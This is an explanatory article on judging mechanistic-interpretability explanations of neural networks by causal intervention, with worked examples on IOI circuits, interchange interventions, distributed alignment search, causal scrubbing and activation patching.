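# Judging Explanations of Neural Networks by Causal Intervention

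## What it means to test an explanation of a network by intervention

A neural network is a long calculation, and training determines its numerical settings, called weights. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to solve its task, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. Their explanations are usually simpler than the network itself. An explanation may be a small part of the network, a short algorithm, a more readable model that stands in for the original, or a sentence such as "this part detects repeated names". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of details that researchers can already see but do not understand.

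The network under study is the target, and the simpler object used to explain it is a proxy explanation. Judging a proxy explanation partly means checking whether its outputs match the target's, but the explanation usually also includes a claim about the inside of the target. For example, it may claim that a certain part detects repeated names. If that is true, replacing the part's activity with its activity on a sentence without a repeat should make the network behave as though no name had been repeated. Testing the explanation by intervention means making this replacement and checking whether the network behaves as predicted.

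### A network as a causal model

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) illustrates the idea with a small network that is a chain of three functions. The first turns the input $X$ into the values, or activations, of a hidden layer, $H_1 = f_1(X)$. The second turns those into the activations of another hidden layer, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, and the third produces the output, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. The functions are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations and output.

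These equations already form a structural causal model, the formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. Such a model has exogenous variables, which come from outside the system (here only $X$), and endogenous variables, which the system computes (here $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$). Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. A network's equations are the program it runs, so researchers don't have to guess them as they do in most sciences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical inferences, also includes the distribution of inputs in the causal model. By that definition, the same network is a different object of study when it runs on arithmetic problems than when it runs on film reviews.

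An intervention crosses out one equation and writes in something else. Suppose $f_1$ doubles its input, $f_2$ adds one and $f_3$ multiplies by three. With $X = 1$ the layers hold 2 and 3, and the output is 9. Now set $H_1$ to 10 by hand, which Pearl's notation writes as $do(H_1 = 10)$. The input stays at 1, $H_2$ recomputes to 11, and the output becomes 33. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, define the effect of such a change as the output measure $m$ in the ordinary run minus the same measure in the altered one:

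$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

with $z$ standing for the internal variable. Here that gives 9 − 33 = −24. Writing in a fixed value is a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another function, so that the variable still responds to its causes but in a different way. A third common move, activation patching, copies in the value that the variable took during a run on some other input.

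The size of an intervention's effect, the inputs on which it appears, and whether the explanation predicted it can all count for or against an explanation. Finding only that an intervention has some effect shows little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that in simple feedforward networks, intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the wiring diagram the researcher started with.

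### The running example

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. It keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the starting value plus everything earlier layers have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) singles out this additive structure as what allows researchers to split the computation into contributions from separate components.

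Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and brings over a transformed mixture of the information at those tokens. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP transforms each position separately. A neuron is a single number in a list of activations and the smallest unit that a researcher can set by hand.

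GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They believed this was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. The model is tiny by current standards, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token, the sentence templates vary in controlled ways, and there is existing literature to compare against.

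Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name comes ahead of every other token, not just "John". The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, so it suits a study of that choice.

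The experiments also need a second prompt to compare with the original. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence templates and filled them with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so no single answer is correct. The original sentence is called the clean prompt and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt. If copying a head's activations from the corrupted run into the clean run shrinks the logit difference, the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts.

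Through experiments of this kind, they arrived at a circuit (a subset of components said to produce the behaviour) of 26 heads in seven groups. They say the circuit finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. On the example sentence, it works roughly as follows.

- *Previous Token Heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next position, "went".
- *Duplicate Token Heads*, active at the second "John", attend back to the first and record where it stood.
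- *Induction Heads* do the same job by a longer route, using what the Previous Token Heads left at "went".
- *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for the subject, John) carry that record to the final word, "to", where it lowers the attention that the next group pays to "John".
- *Name Mover Heads* attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- *Negative Name Mover Heads* push the other way and make the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
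- *Backup Name Mover Heads* mostly start moving names only when a researcher has disabled the regular ones.

The account covers little besides attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in all of their main experiments, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first layer is removed. So even this much-cited circuit explains only part of the computation.

### Three uses of intervention

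People intervene on networks for different reasons, and the same operation can support very different conclusions depending on the reason.

Control is the most practical. An engineer who wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests can average the residual stream over prompts it refuses, subtract the average over prompts it answers, and then subtract some multiple of the resulting vector from the residual stream while the model runs. This often works, which shows that the direction influences refusal but not how the model arrives at a refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may disturb several things at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

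A second use of intervention is to find out which components cause a behaviour. The researcher starts with a vague hypothesis or none, changes each head or neuron in turn, and records the effect on the output. The researcher can use the resulting ranking to choose which components to study, but it doesn't reveal much about what the top-ranked component computes.

Verification starts with an existing explanation and tests what it implies about which changes will matter and which will not. For example, Wang and colleagues suspected that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. If so, patching in these heads' output from a sentence where the positions differ should lower the logit difference, while patching it in from a sentence with other names in the same positions should not. The first patch lowered the logit difference by at least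 88% as much as disrupting the S-Inhibition Heads did, and the second by less than 8% as much. Either prediction could have failed, and ranking the heads by importance would not have shown whether they pass on the position or the name.

### Why observation is too weak

Observing a network without intervening on it is easier, and for several years this was the main approach. According to Mueller and colleagues, the large pretrained language models of the late 2010s were too big for older methods of analysis, so researchers turned to probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment, from a layer's activations. Researchers began intervening on activations in 2017 and 2018, and the approach became popular after a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues that assigned causal importance scores to neurons and attention heads.

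A probe can find information that the network does not use. In the three-step network, suppose $H_1$ consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and $f_2$ uses only $a$. If $b$ tracks sentiment, a probe on $H_1$ will predict sentiment perfectly, but setting $b$ to any other value does not change $Y$.

Probes can succeed even on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with BERT, an early transformer from Google, in which probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences well above chance. The same probes, trained on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights, did well enough that no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations retain some information about the input words, and the probe uses that. When the researchers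 probed another model for the latitude and longitude of place names, its final layers did beat the randomised versions. This shows that training put the information in a layer, but not that later layers use it.

One fix is amnesic probing, which turns the probe into an intervention. The researcher finds the direction that a probe relies on, removes it from the activations, and lets the rest of the network run. Barez and colleagues describe limits to what the result can show. If the behaviour gets worse, the removed information probably mattered, unless the removal also took out something else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may still have been using the information, with a second copy elsewhere making up for the loss.

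Watching inputs and outputs is no better for telling mechanisms apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One candidate circuit uses only $A$, with $B$ held at 0, and the other uses only $B$, with $A$ held at 0.

| Test | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B |
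|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows cover every possible input, and both circuits get them right, so more data could not reveal an error in either. Setting the nodes by hand reveals an error in each circuit, and only the explanation that includes both nodes gets every row right. This example is easier than real cases because its designers knew which two interventions to try. In a large network, choosing the interventions is the hard part, and several explanations may pass every test that anyone thinks to run.

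Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Both circuits in the table are behaviourally faithful on every input, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

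### Known wiring and unlimited experiments

A clinical trial randomises because no patient can both take the drug and not take it, and because the causal chain inside the body is largely unknown. Neither problem applies to a neural network. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing a single number the second time, and compare the outcomes. Measurement error is negligible, and deleting an attention head requires no ethical approval. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will, but observe that understanding has remained elusive.

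Testing an explanation by intervention is difficult partly because there are so many possible experiments. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads to remove. For each set, the researcher must also choose what to put in place of the missing activity. Heads are a coarse unit, and a researcher who prefers to work with directions in the residual stream has infinitely many to choose from. The researcher has to decide which of these experiments bear on the explanation, and that decision can change the verdict.

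Results also need interpreting. If replacing an attention head's output changes the network's output, the head may have carried the relevant information, or the replacement value may have been one that later layers never receive in normal use. If the network's output does not change, the head may be irrelevant, or a backup head may have compensated for it. In all of these cases, the causal effect of the particular intervention is beyond dispute, but its implications for how the network normally works are open to question.

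### Networks with a built-in circuit

Even with complete access to a trained language model's weights, nobody can look up whether the circuit a method reports is the right one. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanism they know in advance, so that they can check these methods against a known answer.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that executes it. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled network, one MLP layer marks each "x", one attention head averages the marks, and each result has its own dimensions of the residual stream. Since we know where the computation happens, which we usually don't, we can tell when an interpretability method locates it in the wrong place.

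Compiled networks, however, look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that each quantity has its own space, where a trained network would pack several together. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and then fail on a real model. InterpBench is meant to be more realistic. It contains 86 transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent, with added penalties that push each one towards a prescribed circuit. During training, the procedure swaps internal values between two inputs, makes the matching swap in the prescribed circuit, and penalises the network if the outputs differ. Gupta and colleagues show a case in which a network passes every such check while a node outside the circuit still influences the answer, so their stricter version also swaps values outside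 the circuit and penalises any resulting change in output.

Eighty-five of the models implement small programs of the kind that Tracr compiles. The remaining one performs a simplified version of the IOI task with six layers of four heads each, and has built-in counterparts of the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. Even in these models the guarantee is limited, because components outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, and training suppresses their other effects only on inputs from the task. Each network also performs only one task, whereas a head in GPT-2 small may contribute to many. Failure on InterpBench is therefore good reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still not work on a network that nobody designed.

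## Stating the claim so that an intervention can test it

Explanations differ in how much they imply about the result of an intervention. Asiaee divides the explanations that researchers test by intervention into component-effect claims and abstraction claims.

A component-effect claim is that certain heads, neurons or connections in a network cause a behaviour, for example, that the S-Inhibition Heads help GPT-2 small pick the right name. If this is true, disrupting those heads should lower the logit difference. But we can't use the claim to predict which answer the network will give after a particular change, because it doesn't describe what the heads compute.

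An abstraction claim adds a simpler causal model and holds that the network behaves like it, both on ordinary inputs and under matching interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests such a claim about the IOI task. The simple model's one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John ... Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"). The model answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. If the network works this way, then copying its version of that variable from an ABAB sentence into a run on an ABBA sentence should switch its answer from A to B. Every such swap has one correct result, so an abstraction claim is much easier to refute than a component-effect claim. If a researcher is right that a head matters but wrong about what it computes, only the component-effect claim is true.

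### Translating between the network and the simple model

To test an abstraction claim, a researcher needs a way to translate between the network and the simple model. Geiger and colleagues use a pair of maps. The state map, $\tau$, takes the network's activations and returns values for the simple model's variables. In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and any leftover neurons have no effect on the map's output. The intervention map, $\omega$, takes a change to the network and returns the corresponding change to the simple model.

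The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, $h_1 = 2(a+b)$ and $h_2 = c$, and the output is $h_1/2 + h_2$. The state map halves $h_1$ to get $S$, and the intervention map turns "set $h_1$ to 18" into "set $S$ to 9".

On the input (1, 2, 3), $h_1$ is 6 and the output is 6. Now set $h_1$ to 18. There are two ways to find out what this means for the simple model:

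- Intervene, then translate. The network recomputes its output as 9 + 3 = 12, and the state map turns $h_1 = 18$ into $S = 9$.
- Translate, then intervene. The intervention map gives $S = 9$, and the simple model computes 9 + 3 = 12.

Both routes end with $S = 9$ and an output of 12. The requirement that they always agree is the commuting condition:

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}).$$

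Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the network under intervention $I$, and "Solve" means running a model and reading the values of all its variables. If the equation holds for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Asiaee defines the intervention map in the opposite direction, from the simple model to the network, but the comparison is the same.

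Although $\omega$ could cover any change to the activations, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which are activation patching with a prediction attached. They record an activation during a run on a source input and put it into the same location during a run on a base input. This makes translation easy, because the recorded activation stands for whatever value the simple model's variable has on the source. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can fail when two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, because no state map can be right about both.

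### Counting the swaps that match

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). If the chosen location holds $a + b$, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, the base still supplies $c = 3$, and the output should be 12. A rival hypothesis is that the network computes $b + c$ first and stores that sum at this location. In that case, the swap brings in 5 + 9 = 14, the base supplies $a = 1$, and the output should be 15. Without the swap, both hypotheses predict 6 for the base, and they agree on every other input too.

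An output of 12 would rule out the rival but would not establish that the location holds $a + b$. If the location held only $c$, the swap would bring in 9 and the base would supply 1 + 2, so the output would again be 12. Other pairs of inputs distinguish these cases. In the table, the third column gives an imagined network's output after each swap, and the remaining columns give what each hypothesis predicts.

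| Base | Source | Observed | If it holds a + b | If it holds b + c | If it holds c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 3, 7) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| (5, 1, 4) | (2, 6, 1) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Here it is 100% for $a + b$ and 25% for each alternative. The rival succeeds only in the last row, by coincidence, because its prediction matches that of $a + b$ whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source. A test set full of such pairs would give the rival a high IIA, so an IIA is meaningful only with a description of how the researcher chose the pairs.

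If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When they differ, IIA is a stricter test. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA, which means it solves the task in some way other than the proposed one.

IIA is weaker than the commuting condition because it compares only outputs, while the condition requires every variable to match. IIA also needs a baseline, since a worthless hypothesis will match about half the time on a task with yes-or-no answers.

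For a very small network, a researcher can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, one for each intermediate result. A network they built by hand to follow the algorithm passes on every combination. A language model has far too many possible swaps to try, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample, and the estimate has a margin of error.

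### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each intermediate result in its own neurons, which trained networks rarely do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on hierarchical equality. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the space of activations in a hidden layer.

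A rotated version of the adder shows why this helps. Suppose the two hidden neurons hold mixtures of $S = a + b$ and $c$:

$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c.$$

Later layers can still recover the total, which is $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$. With base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's $S$ with the source's should give 14. Copying over $h_1$ alone gives 8.56, and copying over $h_2$ alone gives 15.44, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the network has no such variable. The researcher has to undo the rotation first, which gives $S = 4$ and $c = 5$ for the base and $S = 9$ for the source. Replacing 4 with 9 and rotating back sets the neurons to 1.4 and 10.2, and the output is 14.

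In this example we know the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from data, in the following steps.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions that each variable will occupy, and starts from some initial rotation.
2. The procedure runs a base and a source, rotates both hidden states, copies the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotates back, and lets the rest of the network run.
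3. It compares the output with the algorithm's answer for the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The network's own weights do not change.
4. After many such adjustments, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

DAS searches for the location where the hypothesis works best, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score at a location chosen in advance. A low score may mean that the hypothesis is false, but it may also mean that the variable is in another layer or needs more dimensions, or that training got stuck at a poor solution.

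### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead replaces activations with others that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

In the first adder, $h_1$ depends only on $a + b$. This sum is 3 on both (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8), so replacing $h_1$ in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, and it does. If the hypothesis were instead that $h_1$ depends only on $b + c$, which is 5 on (1, 2, 3), then taking $h_1$ from (7, 1, 4) should also leave the output unchanged. But $h_1$ is 7 + 1 = 8 on that input, and the output becomes 11. In a deep network, the procedure works backwards from the output and replaces the activation of every component that the hypothesis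 covers in this way. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from random inputs. The hypothesis passes if the network still performs about as well as before.

Asiaee places causal scrubbing on the boundary between the two kinds of claim. It can test how well a simplified account stands in for the network or measure how much the selected components matter, depending on the score a researcher reports.

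Causal scrubbing can also accept a false claim. Suppose someone claims that $h_1$ keeps track of $a$ and $b$ separately. Causal scrubbing then allows replacements only from inputs with the same $a$ and the same $b$, and none of these changes the output, so the false claim passes. The commuting condition rejects it because no state map could recover two numbers from their sum. More generally, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared causal scrubbing, the method of Geiger and colleagues and a third approach in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

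### When the map does the computing

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible recoding of a layer. Allowing so many recodings is a serious problem.

Suppose the adder has three hidden neurons holding $a + b$, $c$ and $b$, and its output is the sum of the first two. This network adds $a$ and $b$ first and doesn't use the third neuron. But we can also describe its hidden state with the coordinates $b + c$ (the second neuron plus the third), $a$ (the first minus the third) and $b$. Swapping $b + c$ from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) changes these coordinates to 14, 1 and 2. They translate back into neurons holding 3, 12 and 2, so the output is 15, as the rival hypothesis predicts. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the rival has an IIA of 100% even though the network never uses $b + c$.

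The swap set the second neuron, which normally holds $c$, to 12, which is 14 minus the 2 in the unused neuron. The translation therefore did the arithmetic needed to make the prediction come true. The recoding is linear, but no rotation of these three neurons would produce the same result.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps this is possible almost everywhere. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as tested by interchange interventions, under five conditions:

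- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
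- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input has its own hidden state, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the hidden state and compute any variable of any algorithm. After the swap, the map only has to produce a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The proof would not apply to the adder without its spare neuron, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would give the same hidden state but have different values of $b + c$.

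Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because proving that they exist does not show that anyone can find them. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On hierarchical equality, with rotations, the intermediate results had seemed easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network and hard to find in the third. With the more powerful map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

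They then tested the ABAB–ABBA algorithm on Pythia, a family of small open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the IOI task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. IIA was also perfect at every size for models with random weights. The theorem does not cover these models, because they do not solve the task. A model that has learned nothing about sentences cannot be running an algorithm for them, so the trained map must have supplied the computation. Probes could earlier read sentiment from a randomised BERT for a similar reason. Intervening was supposed to protect against this kind of mistake, but it does not when the map is flexible enough.

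One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, scored only about 50%, or chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the reversible network was too small, because the hidden layers seem to contain the information.

Researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma when they choose which maps to allow between a network's activations and the variables in a hypothesis. If they allow only simple maps, they may miss variables that the network uses but encodes in a complicated way. Almost any hypothesis will pass with powerful maps, and there is no principled way to decide how powerful a map can be.

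### Restricting the maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Their results give this some support. The largest Pythia model starts to learn the IOI task about 3,000 steps into training. IIA with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most powerful map had near-perfect IIA from the beginning. So the rotation seems to track what the model has learned. They share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may be learning part of the task.

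A linear restriction would miss any causal variable that a network stores non-linearly. As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. They store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, so several symbols can overlap along one line.

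Requiring recodings to be linear may also be the wrong restriction, since a linear recoding was enough to mislead us about the adder. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider coordinates grouped into blocks, with each block standing for one concept. They prove that recoding the values inside a block preserves every abstraction built on the blocks, even if the recoding is non-linear. Shuffling the coordinates also preserves every abstraction, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other reversible recoding breaks at least one abstraction, although it may leave a particular one intact.

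Their example of a harmful recoding takes two binary variables, keeps the second, and replaces the first with a variable that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Setting this new variable to 0 means copying the second variable into the original first one, so the intervention no longer sets a fixed value. Similarly, in the adder, setting $b + c$ to 14 meant setting one neuron to 14 minus the value of another. On this view, the danger comes from mixing blocks. But the theorem takes the blocks as given, and in a trained language model most of the effort goes into finding them.

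### Testing on unseen inputs

The other response is to check whether the map still works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of those names, IIA was low. Their maps had done well on new sentences that reused the training names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

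Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough notion of computation, almost any physical system computes almost anything. But Geiger, Harding and Icard think some strange maps are still useful. If the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, a map that lets us control it through meaningful variables already gives us much of what we want from a causal explanation.

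Usually we also want to predict what the system will do next. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictured faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If she really compares the two relations, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. For a network to do the same, its own processing has to give the new input the right value, "same" or "different". An elaborate map fitted to the old inputs gives us no reason to expect that it will. They therefore want narrower maps when the aim is prediction, and cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. They leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks.

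They are also somewhat reassured that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding the maps. That is reasonable for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not for the Pythia experiments, where near-perfect maps were easy to train even for random models. Those results are a reason to use the control that revealed the problem with the sentiment probes, which is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores.

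### A variable that does not cause the output

Restricting the maps does not help with a puzzle posted on the online forum LessWrong. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a network with two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The network copies $X_1$ to an internal node, $X_3$, and from there to the output, $X_5$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output. But the two inputs are always equal in the data, so the network only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

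The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, each of which copies the one before. The state map correctly matches $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to $X_5$, but it matches $Y_1$ to $X_2$, the input that does nothing. The explanation still passes the test, because every intervention on the middle node gives matching results. For example, if we start from (0, 0) and set $X_3$ to 1, the network outputs 1, and so does the chain when $Y_2$ is set to 1. But the explanation names the wrong input as the cause, so on the input (1, 0) it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

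One commenter replied that this is true of any abstraction, because for any set of tested inputs someone could construct a network that agrees with the explanation on all of them and departs from it on the next input. The post's author agreed that this is unsurprising and that researchers need to state assumptions that exclude such cases. But the author objected to the explanation because it is wrong about what causes the output even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are correct.

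Another commenter suggested restricting the explanation to cases where $X_1 = X_2$. The author accepted that the restricted explanation would make correct predictions, but not that it would be a good account of the mechanism. The restriction at least shows that the missing experiment is to change one input without changing the other.

Real datasets have the same problem. In every IOI sentence, the name to avoid is both the repeated name and the subject of the second clause, so claiming that certain heads track repetition leads to the same predictions throughout the task as claiming that they track the subject. To tell these claims apart, a researcher needs sentences in which a name has only one of these properties, such as the corrupted prompt with three names, where "Emma" is the subject but no name repeats.

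## Choosing what to put in place of a component's activity

To test a claim about a component, researchers replace its activity, usually with zero, an average, or the activity from a run on another sentence. These replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons because they remove different things.

### Three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, explains activation patching with two landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the goal is to find which components carry the information that makes the answers differ. With the Eiffel Tower sentence as the clean prompt and the Colosseum sentence as the corrupted one, the procedure is as follows.

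1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let everything downstream recompute.

If the output of the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component's activation carried some information about the landmark. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every head, layer or position they want to test and plot the results.

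Denoising copies clean activity into a corrupted run and tests whether that activity is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activity into a clean run and tests whether the clean activity is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can rank components differently because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. However, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found close agreement between them when the clean and corrupted prompts were very similar.

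A denoising result is easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that a clean activation from a late layer was computed from clean activity in all the layers before it. Restoring it may bring back the right answer even if earlier components did most of the computation needed to produce that answer.

To compare patches, researchers put the patched run on a scale between the other two:

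$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. In a noising experiment, the same score would mean that the patch destroyed a quarter of it. Scores can fall outside 0 to 1. A patch that lowered the corrupted run's logit difference from −1 to −2 would score −0.25. If the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and a small change can produce a very large score.

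### What to measure at the output

The recovery score also depends on the output measure. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "John" 20% and all other tokens 20%, and an intervention changes these to 30%, 10% and 60%. "Mary" is still three times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same as before. The probability of "Mary" has halved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two distributions over all tokens, has risen from 0 to about 0.33:

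$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}.$$

Here the intervention may have disrupted a component that makes names in general more likely. The logit difference does not measure this effect, which is appropriate if the claim is only about the choice between Mary and John. KL divergence is better for a claim about everything the network predicts.

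The same change in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. A component that always makes the same contribution to the logit will therefore look important in one run and negligible in another when its effect is measured in probability. Logits suit transformers better because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit roughly add up too.

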